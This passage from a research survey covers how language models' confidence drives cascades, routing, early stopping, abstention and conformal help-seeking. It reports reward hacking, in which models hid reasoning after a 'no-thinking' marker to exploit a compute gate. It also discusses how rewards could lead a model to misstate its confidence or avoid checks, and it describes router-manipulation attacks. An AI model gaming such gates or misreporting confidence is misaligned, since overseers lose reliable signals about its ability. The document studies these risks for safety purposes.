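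In this example, moving the threshold would fix both faults because the model still ranks the questions correctly. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) proves more generally that rescaling confidence does not change the trade-off between how many answers the system accepts and how many of those are wrong, as long as the cases stay in the same order. If a distortion changes that order, no threshold can restore it.

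*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) nevertheless reports that calibration improved cascades of small and large models. The results are probably compatible, because the gate depends on how much more confident one model is than the other, and rescaling each model separately can change how questions rank by that difference.

### Early exits and cascades

A deep network passes an image through many layers, although a few are often enough to recognize it. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) describes networks with a small classifier at each of several layers. Computation stops at the first classifier whose prediction has low enough entropy or high enough confidence. Hong and colleagues set the thresholds on held-out images to save as much computation as possible while losing at most 5% or 15% of the network's best accuracy.

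Cascades apply the same idea to whole models. In *Knowledge Access Beats Model Size* (2026), the cheapest model answers first, and a program averages the log-probabilities of its tokens, then converts an average of −3 or less to a confidence of 0 and an average of 0 to a confidence of 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the next model takes over when the geometric mean of the token probabilities is below e^(−1.5), or about 22%. *ReDAct* (2026) uses a similar signal at each step of an agent's task. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, a small model that handed about 15% of the steps to a large model matched the large model's performance.

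Stated confidence can also work if it varies from case to case. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tests cascades for grading students' work. A cascade of two Claude models matched the larger model's grading quality at 76% lower cost. A small Gemini model stated nearly the same high confidence every time, so the gate could not use it to select which cases to send on.

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng et al., 2026) studied a system in which the most confident of several agents speaks next. In the main setting, the agents stated 79% confidence on average and were right 52% of the time, but right answers tended to get higher confidence than wrong ones. In two settings with Gemma models, choosing the most confident agent did 5.6 and 11.2 percentage points worse than choosing at random. Lowering all the confidences equally would not have helped,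 since the same agent would still have been the most confident.

Some developers train a separate router to decide which model should answer a question. *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (2026) trains one to predict when a weak and a strong model will disagree, which requires no answer key, and reports better routing than with standard internal confidence signals. A poor choice of training loss can distort a router's decisions even when nothing rewards the distortion. In one test in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), the best policy handles 85% of cases itself and defers the other 15%. One published loss produced a router that never deferred. Another produced a router that deferred 87% of the time, which reduced the system's accuracy from a possible 88% to 55%. Three other losses produced results close to the best policy.

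A simple rule outside the model may be better than the model at deciding when to call an expert. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* compared the two, keeping the model's and the expert model's answers fixed. When a program made the decision by calculating expected scores, it earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than when the models decided. But the program did just as well using the model's overall accuracy on earlier questions instead of its confidence in each question, so the gain came from calculating the expected score correctly rather than from the question-by-question confidence.

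*Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a set of candidate answers, built to include the right answer at a rate the user chooses. The system accepts an answer if the set has one member and otherwise calls a larger model. The guarantee depends on calibration data, so a developer who trains the model further would have to recalibrate.

### Stopping a chain of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers often sample many such chains and choose the final answer by vote. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents *DeepConf*, a method that stops unpromising chains early. It scores each token by the average negative log-probability of the most likely candidates, and this score is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability. It then averages the scores over the latest 2,048 tokens.

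For every question, the model first writes 16 complete chains. The stricter version of DeepConf sets a confidence threshold that only the most confident tenth of these chains would pass. It abandons any later chain as soon as the chain's running average confidence falls below the threshold, and weights the remaining votes by confidence. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote or the model has started 512 chains. The table compares this version with an ordinary vote among 512 chains on three mathematics competitions.

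| Model and test | Ordinary vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 86.4% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 92.4% | 55.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.1% | 97.9% | 84.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76.2% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 99.9% on AIME 2025 comes from a version that completes all 512 chains before filtering them, so that version does not achieve the 84.7% saving. On HMMT, the same filter reduced GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's confidence in wrong answers and recommend keeping 90% of the chains in these cases.

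DeepConf sets its threshold separately for each question, so a model that became equally overconfident in all its chains would still keep the same ones. The filtering would do harm if the model became more confident in wrong chains than in right ones. Averaged over a whole chain, DeepConf's signal is also a form of self-certainty, which Zhao and colleagues used as a reward. A developer who trained a model with that reward and then applied DeepConf would be filtering by a quantity that training had directly increased. Fu and colleagues suggest using DeepConf's early stopping during reinforcement learning, in which case the confidence threshold would affect training itself.

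Other rules try to detect when the model is ready to answer. Razaviyayn and Feizi (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, observe that correct reasoning chains often become confident early, while incorrect ones run long and their confidence fluctuates. Their method therefore tracks confidence in interim answers, and it uses 25 to 50% fewer tokens than full-length reasoning. *ConCISE* (2025) measures how likely the model is to continue with a phrase expressing confidence, and stops at a threshold of 0.5. Extending a chain until the model is confident carries a risk. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) finds that, in small models on questions with built-in traps, more reasoning can raise confidence without a matching rise in accuracy.

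### More samples for uncertain questions in training

A model learns nothing from a question when its sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and drawing more samples makes a mix more likely. If a question has a 10% chance of a right answer, four samples include both right and wrong answers 34% of the time, and seven do so 52% of the time. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) trains a rule to reallocate samples on this basis. In its example, 16 samples would normally be split evenly among four questions. The rule instead stops after two samples on each of two questions that have already produced mixed results, and gives the other two questions five and seven.

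*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) explains why giving the hardest questions the most attempts often fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attempt after k others adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving the question at least once. After four attempts, a fifth adds 8.2 percentage points when p is 20%, but only 1.0 when p is 1% and about 0.01 when p is 90%. On collections of questions that a model mostly failed, the best published rule for giving harder questions more attempts achieved at most 13% of the possible gain, even when it was given the true success rates.

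How much a better rule helps depends on the information available in advance. When the program had a related model's record on the same questions, one raised the share solved in Bae's hardest collection from 14% to 27%. Without such a record, no rule beat taking the unsolved questions in turn. The gain also nearly disappeared when the checking program accepted 5% of wrong answers. In reinforcement learning, the previous pass through the questions provides a record without extra computation, though it describes an earlier version of the model.

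*XRPO* (2025) gives more samples to questions with varied results, but warns that this neglects hard questions on which every attempt fails. For those, it shows the model worked solutions to similar problems. A gate based on agreement also overlooks questions on which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026), a method for models that have finished training, stops sampling a question if the first few answers agree, so it would draw no extra samples from the model of Rahman and colleagues that had learned to answer 0 to everything.

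### Routing in deployed products

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT as a fast model, a reasoning model and a router that chose between them. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the router's choice depended on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continuously trained the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct.

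OpenAI doesn't list the model's own confidence among the router's inputs, but that confidence could still influence the router through users' behavior. Users who don't notice an error have no reason to switch models, so a confident wrong answer could train the router as if the fast model had been good enough.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced the end of automatic switching for users of the free and low-cost Go plans, saying it wanted to give them more choice (*ChatGPT release notes*, 2026). These users would get the fast model unless they selected reasoning themselves. The change affected hundreds of millions of users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which cites WIRED. With GPT-6, paying users choose a thinking level, and the Business plan has a setting for automatic extra thinking, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and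 other models in ChatGPT*.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude itself decides whether to reason about each request and for how long. Anthropic has no separate router for this. Developers can set an effort level or add instructions to the prompt, but the effect of instructions can depend on their exact wording, and no effort level guarantees reasoning on every request. Because Claude's decisions about reasoning are part of its behavior, any training that changes that behavior can change those decisions too.

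### Inputs designed to mislead a gate

Outsiders can also manipulate a confidence gate. Hong and colleagues altered images in ways people would not notice to keep the early classifiers uncertain. This removed 90 to 100% of the benefit of early exits and multiplied response times by 1.5 to 5 in a typical setup that splits the network between a small device and a remote server. Older attacks, which aimed only to cause wrong answers, often made the networks stop sooner because the early classifiers became confident in wrong answers.

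Later work found similar weaknesses in language-model routers. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, showed that adding text to a query could send it to the more expensive model without making the answer worse. The attack worked on open-source and commercial routers, and filtering out unnatural text was not an adequate defense. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries reach the expensive model unusually often. *RerouteGuard* (2026) adds that attackers can also direct queries to weaker or less secure models.

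In these attacks, an outsider changes the input but not the model's parameters. The attacks show that a gate's score can change even when the question's difficulty does not. Training could produce the same distortion only if the gate's decision affected the model's reward.

### Rewards that favor inflated or deflated confidence

Consider a system in which a model that uses little compute passes a question to a more accurate model when it reports low confidence. If training rewards the first model whenever the system's final answer is right, with no penalty for passing questions on, it gains by always reporting low confidence, as in the earlier example of a help threshold. If the reward instead counts only the first model's own right answers, it gains by reporting high confidence on every question. If the reward is the percentage of its own answers that are right, it gains by keeping only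 the easiest questions.

A model can also protect its reputation by reporting low confidence. *The Confidence Game* points out that an agent can suppress evidence about its ability by getting the user to reject its help. The first model in a cascade can do the same if nobody checks its answers to the questions it passes on.

A reward can discourage both needless deferral and overconfident errors. *Learning When to Collaborate* (2026) trains a medical router that gets partial credit for deferring a correct answer and a penalty for an overconfident error. Suppose a direct answer earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong, while a deferred answer earns 0.5 if it was right and 0 otherwise. Answering directly then earns more on average when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. The paper cautions that the trained router need not follow the theoretical threshold.

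In the clearest observed case of a model exploiting a computation gate, it exploited a label instead of a confidence estimate. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn when to skip reasoning. One such reward gives a right answer 2 without reasoning and 1 with it, and a wrong answer −1 without reasoning and 0 with it. The program labels a response as non-reasoning if it begins with the marker that ends the reasoning, so a model can write the marker first and reason afterwards. If the model is right 80% of the time whether it reasons before or after the marker, this raises its expected reward from 0.8 to 1.4.

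After its first stage of training, an existing model called AutoThink still reasoned in responses that were supposed to skip reasoning. On AIME 2024 problems, these responses averaged 10,845 tokens, nearly as many as the 11,976 in its openly reasoned ones. This is reward hacking, and it defeated the gate's purpose of saving computation. A single length limit for all questions helps little, because hard questions can need long answers even without reasoning. Gan and colleagues instead set the limit for each question at twice the average length of the final solution in reasoned responses to it. A response over the limit gets a reward of −2. Their models were more accurate than the originals and used about half as many tokens. Fewer than 10% of their unreasoned responses still contained hidden reasoning.

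### How length penalties affect the signal

Many developers reduce the computation used for reasoning by penalizing length. In the common form that *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes, a right answer earns 1 minus a small amount per token and a wrong one earns 0. The paper finds that mixing length into the correctness reward often lowers performance. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which Llama-3.2-1B lost 0.005 per token whether or not it was right. After 50 training steps, its average answer on GSM8K had shrunk from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average reward, calculated from these figures, nevertheless rose from 0.539 − 0.392 = 0.147 to 0.356 − 0.147 = 0.209.

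Such a penalty can also change the model's internal confidence. *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression* (2025) explains that shortening a chain of reasoning lowers entropy, whereas training for accuracy through exploration raises it. If entropy falls and accuracy does not improve, a cascade that keeps its old entropy threshold will pass on too few questions, as in the 1,500-unit case. The penalty also discourages words such as "wait" and "however", which Fu and colleagues found often accompany the sharp drops in confidence that DeepConf detects. If the model dropped these words, the signal would become less reliable even though the model had misreported nothing.

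*Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the length penalty on right answers to questions the model seldom solves, so its answers to hard problems can be longer. In principle, a model could get the weaker penalty by failing more often. Ordinary updates would not teach it to do this, because among the model's attempts at a question, only the right answers benefit from the weaker penalty, and the wrong ones still score badly.

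As with help thresholds, a search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that trained a language model with its own confidence controlling its computation and then measured whether that confidence had shifted. It also found none that tested the same gate before and after training with a length penalty. Developers could run the second test with little extra work by recording, at each stage of training, how many questions the gate sends on and how many the first pass gets right. In the example of 1,000 questions, if the gate went from sending on 300 to sending on 800 while the first pass still got 700 right, that would indicate that the confidence estimate had changed and the model's ability had not.

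## What models know about their own uncertainty and what moves their reports

A gate that relies on a model's stated confidence works only if that confidence carries information about how likely the model is to be right. In training, it also matters whether stated confidence can change while ability stays the same, because a reward could then raise or lower it without improving any answers. Researchers have studied the first question by comparing stated confidence with internal signals, and the second by changing prompts, reasoning text or the model's internal state.

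### Agreement between stated and internal confidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) reported that models could partly predict whether their own answers were right. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) describes this result as coarse calibration on question answering. More recent measurements, mostly on open models, show that the uncertainty models report is often only weakly related to their internal signals.

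Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, had 30 models rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks and compared each rating with the probability the model gave its chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135. It was 0.48 when they first averaged both signals for each combination of model, task and prompt, but a gate has to work on single questions.

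The correlation is weak partly because many ratings cluster near the top of the scale. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It measures AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, for which guessing gives 0.5. AUROC was 0.56 to 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.80 to 0.98 for token probabilities.

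Token probabilities also depend on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five models fixed and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its probability. After a bare question, the probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568, worse than the 0.702 for stated confidence. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, the AUROC was 0.757, better than stated confidence, and the average probability rose from 0.15 to 0.73. A mismatch between stated and internal confidence may therefore come from how the researcher measured internal confidence.

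Most users see words instead of percentages. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether 16 models hedge when their own repeated samples disagree. A second model rated how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and the score for a response was

1 − average |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

The score for an answer is 1 minus the gap between how certain the model sounds and the share of its samples that support the answer. If a model flatly asserts something that only 40% of its samples support, it scores 1 − |1 − 0.4| = 0.4. The final score weights every level of internal confidence equally, so a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5. Without special instructions, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best of four simple prompts for each dataset. Prompts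 that tell the model to reflect on its confidence improved the score by up to 61%.

This score can reward uninformative hedging. A model that gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5 would score about 0.75, more than any of these averages, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model hedges in the right places. Liu and colleagues also found weak correlations between decisiveness and internal confidence for most models. Two methods designed to match confidence to accuracy lowered the faithfulness score from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29.

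### Information that the statements leave out

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers can train a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts something from these numbers, such as whether the answer will be right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, did this for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first measured how often each model answered each question correctly in 50 attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with the success rate, although the prompt had not mentioned confidence.

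A second probe, trained to predict the confidence the model would state, relied on a direction in the activations nearly unrelated to the first probe's, with a cosine below 0.04. Another way of finding the directions gave a cosine of up to 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but as low as −0.63 when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. This suggests that asking for both at once makes the rating worse.

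In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe was better calibrated than the forecasting model's stated probabilities, with a calibration error of 0.044 compared with 0.093. When the model stated 93%, it was right 70% of the time. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect whether a model was calculating with corrupted input. The paper argues that stated confidence mainly reflects whether the output looks plausible, so it can miss an error earlier in the calculation.

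Stated confidence has an internal basis of its own. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced it in Gemma 3 27B to activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model has read the request for a rating. When they copied these activations from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the rating fell, even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged. The activations also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone did. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer automatically and retrieve the result when asked.

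Some of these papers conclude that the model already has the knowledge it needs but fails to report it. The probes can't establish this, because a probe learns from labeled examples and may use information that the model itself never uses. Activations also don't always contain much more information than the outputs. In a later experiment with the same Gemma model on factual questions, a probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the model's output probabilities.

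### Changing the statement but not the answer

Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or irrelevant text before the question. All three raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its correlation with internal confidence. Telling the model to base its rating on its internal probabilities did not significantly help. The added text could also have changed the answers, so a cleaner test keeps the answer fixed.

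Kim and Kang wrote an answer into the prompt and let the model add only the probability. The stated probability depended on which of two accepted spellings they used, and it barely distinguished right answers from plausible wrong ones.

Miao and Ungar changed the activations directly, a technique called *activation steering*. They took the average activations when a model stated high confidence, subtracted the average when it stated low confidence, and added a multiple of the difference while the model rated its confidence. On mathematics problems, this moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the sign of the multiple. The model solved the problems in a separate run without steering, so steering could not affect its accuracy. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response, stronger steering reduced accuracy.

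Some changes of wording matter less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) finds stated confidence fairly stable when the prompt uses a different scale or different words, though less so when the model must choose among verbal expressions of confidence. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less stable than larger ones. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-3B that inflate its stated confidence. Six to eight of the ten most important parts remained the same when the request for confidence was reworded in three ways, so the overconfidence is not just a product of one prompt's wording. Ulmer and colleagues found that commercial models' use of uncertainty expressions depends heavily on the subject and the conversation so far.

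### Whether confidence makes a model abstain

If confidence only affected what a model says about itself, a distorted report would matter only to whoever read it. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence also affects what a model does. They gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, in four phases:

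1. The models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, adjusted for calibration, and asked for a stated confidence separately.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered the activations of one model, Gemma 3 27B, toward high or low confidence.
4. The prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold.

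In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions and answered the rest with 69% accuracy, compared with 64% when it had to answer every question. Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention much better than the question's difficulty or topic did, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained. At a confidence of 77%, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain. The prompt also encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

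Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly toward low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly toward high confidence. The researchers estimate that 67% of steering's effect came from a shift of confidence away from abstaining and toward the real options, and 26% from a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

The 67% needs careful reading because "confidence in abstaining" here means the probability that the model outputs the abstain option, which is almost the same thing as the decision it is supposed to explain. The researchers also built the steering vector from the gap between this probability and that of the best real option. The experiment shows that an internal direction linked to confidence controls abstention, but it is less clear that the model first forms a confidence estimate and then compares it with a threshold.

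The fourth phase separately supports that account, because both the stated threshold and the confidence from the first phase affected abstention. GPT-4o abstained much more often than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

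Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for output probabilities, although it was worse than those probabilities at identifying right answers. The two signals correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. The models stated their confidence in a separate run, so the statement cannot have caused the abstention. More likely, both depend on a shared internal evaluation. These results all come from multiple-choice questions that the models answered without written reasoning, and the steering result comes from one model.

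### One sentence of doubt and the use of tools

When a model reasons in writing, its own words become input for its next decision. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) gave nine open reasoning models questions and a search tool. At the end of the reasoning, they inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model could then continue reasoning before it answered or called the tool. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any systematic difference came from that sentence.

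In all 18 combinations of model and task, doubt led to more tool calls than confidence did. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points, and the range was 1.3 to 66.5. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points. Simply interrupting and restarting the reasoning had almost no effect. A neutral sentence usually had little effect either, though in one case it lowered tool use by 31 points.

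The researchers then checked how many of the changed decisions were well targeted, meaning that the model now called the tool on a question it had failed without help, or now answered by itself a question it had got right. A median of 42% of the changes were well targeted, only 2 percentage points more than if the same number of changes had been made on random questions. Qwen3-4B did better on one task, at nearly 19 points above random.

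The inserted sentence contained no information about the question, so only the model's own judgment could have directed the changes to the right cases. The models had some such judgment, since without the sentence they called the tool a median of 5.6 points more often on questions they would fail than on ones they would solve. But they made little use of this judgment when responding to the sentence. A model that followed the sentence every time would also do no better than random on this measure, so a model that follows it closely has little room to target its changes well.

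### A low confidence score in the middle of a solution

Theron's experiment compares models' confidence in their own reasoning with another model's assessment of it. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each solution, using the correct solution as a reference. At the mistaken step, the models' average confidence was between 95.3% and 99.9%. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence distinguished valid steps from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561, close to chance.

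The models nevertheless responded to a low confidence score when Theron inserted one. He cut off solutions right after a mistake or a correct step, set the confidence scores to 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the correct final answer.

| Model | After a mistake: 95% | After a mistake: 10% | After a correct step: 95% | After a correct step: 10% | Break-even |
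|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 | 56.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 67.3 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 | 44.6 |

The last column gives the percentage of flagged steps that must be mistakes for the low score to help on balance. For Llama, a low score gains 10.2 points after a mistake and loses 13.0 after a correct step, so the break-even point is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. The models' own scores could hardly provide such flags, because in three of the four models, confidence fell by 10 points or more at fewer than 2% of the mistakes.

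These results seem to conflict with the evidence that Gemma evaluates its answers automatically. Timing may explain the difference, since Gemma rated a short, finished answer, while Theron's models rated each step as they wrote it. Miao and Ungar also found that ratings went wrong when the model had to solve the problem in the same response. But the models and tasks differ too, so timing is only one possible explanation.

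### What training could change in the same way

Miao and Ungar's steering adds the same vector to the activations on every question. Training changes the parameters that produce the activations, so it could similarly raise or lower all the reports without changing the model's ability. Reinforcement learning would favor such a change whenever the shifted reports earned more reward, as in the earlier example where the model gets help by reporting 40%. If a prompt or a change of phrasing can move a report, training probably will too. Damani and colleagues already use calibration rewards to move reports deliberately.

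Ordinary training may also shift a model's confidence reports by accident. Zhang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence than the base models they came from. The average calibration error of their statements was 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the base models. The comparison cannot show which part of the training was responsible.

Asking for confidence in a separate run may give better ratings, but it also makes them easier to distort. When a model solves a problem and rates itself in one response, distorting the rating may lower accuracy, as it did under steering, and a reward for correct answers would then discourage the distortion. With separate runs, training could teach the model to change its behavior only when a prompt asks for a rating, which would not affect the reward for correct answers.

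Training could also change a model's decisions without changing any stated number. For example, if a length penalty led the model to write fewer sentences expressing doubt, it might call tools less often, whether or not it needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay's results make this plausible, although a sentence the model writes may affect it differently from one a researcher inserts.

None of these experiments shows a model deliberately misreporting its confidence. Saxena, Upadhyay and Theron wrote the expressions of doubt themselves, and in the steering experiments the researchers changed the activations. Where models overstated their confidence on their own, they had nothing to gain from it, and a tendency to give high numbers is enough to explain the result.

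## Letting confidence decide whether the model acts, abstains or hands over

A model may gain a lot by overstating its confidence if that number is used to decide whether it gets to do a task, but it gains nothing if a researcher only records the number. In *selective prediction*, a system acts on the model's answer when confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains or asks a person. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) cites work on selective prediction going back to Chow in 1970. When confidence in the first answer is low, a computation gate usually gets a second one, but a system that abstains may never get evidence of whether the model would have been right.

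### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of cases the system handles alone, and *selective risk* is the share of those cases it gets wrong. Suppose a model is given 100 cases. It is 95% confident in 40 and gets 38 right, 80% confident in 30 and gets 24 right, and 60% confident in the other 30 and gets 18 right.

| Threshold | Cases handled | Errors | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
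| 90% | 40 | 2 | 40% | 5% |
| 70% | 70 | 8 | 70% | 11% |
| None | 100 | 20 | 100% | 20% |

If training raised every report to 95%, the strictest gate would let all 100 cases through and its selective risk would rise from 5% to 20%. Lowering every report to 60% would instead make the same gate hand every case to a person, so the system would have no errors to count.

Thresholds can be strict in practice. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) tests a hate speech detector that sends a text to human review unless it is at least 96.5% confident in its label. The researchers chose this threshold on clean English text and used it in all their tests, although a threshold that keeps risk acceptable on one kind of text may not do so on another.

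A developer can also let the model decide when to abstain, but its decisions then depend heavily on the prompt. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the questions in SimpleQA, a factual test, when the prompt urged caution, and on 35% when it was neutral. With both prompts, the models tested abstained more often on questions they would have got wrong. However, their stated confidence matched their decisions to abstain more closely than the correctness of their answers.

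### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal prediction* lets an operator choose an error rate, then uses past cases with known answers to set a matching confidence threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies it to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one. A language model writes four possible actions, a program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability. If more than one option meets the threshold, the robot asks the person to choose.

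To decide what counts as plausible, the developers collect 400 scenarios and label each with the right action. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave that action. For a success rate of 85%, the basic method takes the 341st smallest score, because 0.85 × 401 rounds up to 341. If that score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. It asks for help if the plastic bowl gets 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, but acts if they get 0.90 and 0.05.

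The guarantee comes from ranking the scenarios by score. If the new scenario comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 341/401 chance, just over 85%, of being among the 341 smallest, in which case the right action is among the options the robot keeps. This chance is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn, so Ren and colleagues adjust the threshold to make the promised rate hold for 99% of such sets.

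This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. In tests in an office kitchen, GPT-3.5 had a strong bias toward the options labelled D and E, but the system still met its target of 85% by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2. A distorted estimate therefore takes up more human time instead of causing extra errors, provided the distortion was already there at calibration. As with the conformal cascade of language models, any later training would require recalibration.

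The assumption that all scenarios come from the same source also fails in a multi-step task, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues solve this by treating the whole sequence as one case and scoring it by the lowest probability the model gave the right action at any step. In a food-sorting task with a target success rate of 75%, the robot completed 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it needed help at some point in 92% of trials.

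The guarantee also assumes that the person gives the right answer and that the robot can carry out the plan. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

A robot that keeps learning from people has a further problem, because it gets an answer only when it asks. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends conformal prediction to these intermittent answers. Its robot asks more often when the person's behavior seems to have changed.

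### Outcomes that depend on the decision

A bank finds out whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Such data have *selective labels*, meaning that earlier decisions determined which outcomes anyone could observe. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the examples of predicting reoffending from records of pre-trial release and diagnosing patients. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, which they call *verification bias*. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that a test's measured accuracy can be wrong when only selected patients get the definitive examination.

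When a model attempts only the tasks it is confident about, training on the results can correct its overconfidence on those tasks but not its underconfidence on the tasks it declines. Suppose an agent attempts a task only if its confidence is at least 60%. It states 90% confidence on database tasks but completes 70% of them correctly. It states 40% on design tasks, though it would complete 80% of them correctly. Retraining on the results lowers its confidence on database tasks toward 70%, but its confidence on design tasks stays at 40% because it never attempts one. A calibration check on past work would then find nothing wrong, because the agent's confidence matches its results on the tasks it has done.

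*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) discusses this problem in a proposed design where a fast predictor decides which actions a slower system carries out. If the predictor gives an action a low score, the system may never try the action or correct the score. Choosing randomly among only the actions above the threshold doesn't help because, as in active learning, every case needs some chance of selection. In the example, the agent could attempt a random 5% of the design tasks it would otherwise refuse. Out of 1,000 such tasks, it would attempt about 50 and complete about 40, twice as many as its stated confidence predicts.

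Retraining on accepted cases alone can also make a model worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a simple example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. In the example, 90% of loan applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and all of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and a maximum. It predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^θ) for group A and 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for group B.

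With data on everyone, the best this simple model can do is θ = 0, which gives both groups a 50% predicted chance of repaying. But any θ above 0 puts group A below 50%, so a bank with a threshold of 50% lends only to group B. Those borrowers all repay, and retraining on them pushes θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model then predicts 95% for group B and 5% for group A, although everyone in group A would have repaid. The applicants never react to the model, so the error doesn't depend on performative prediction.

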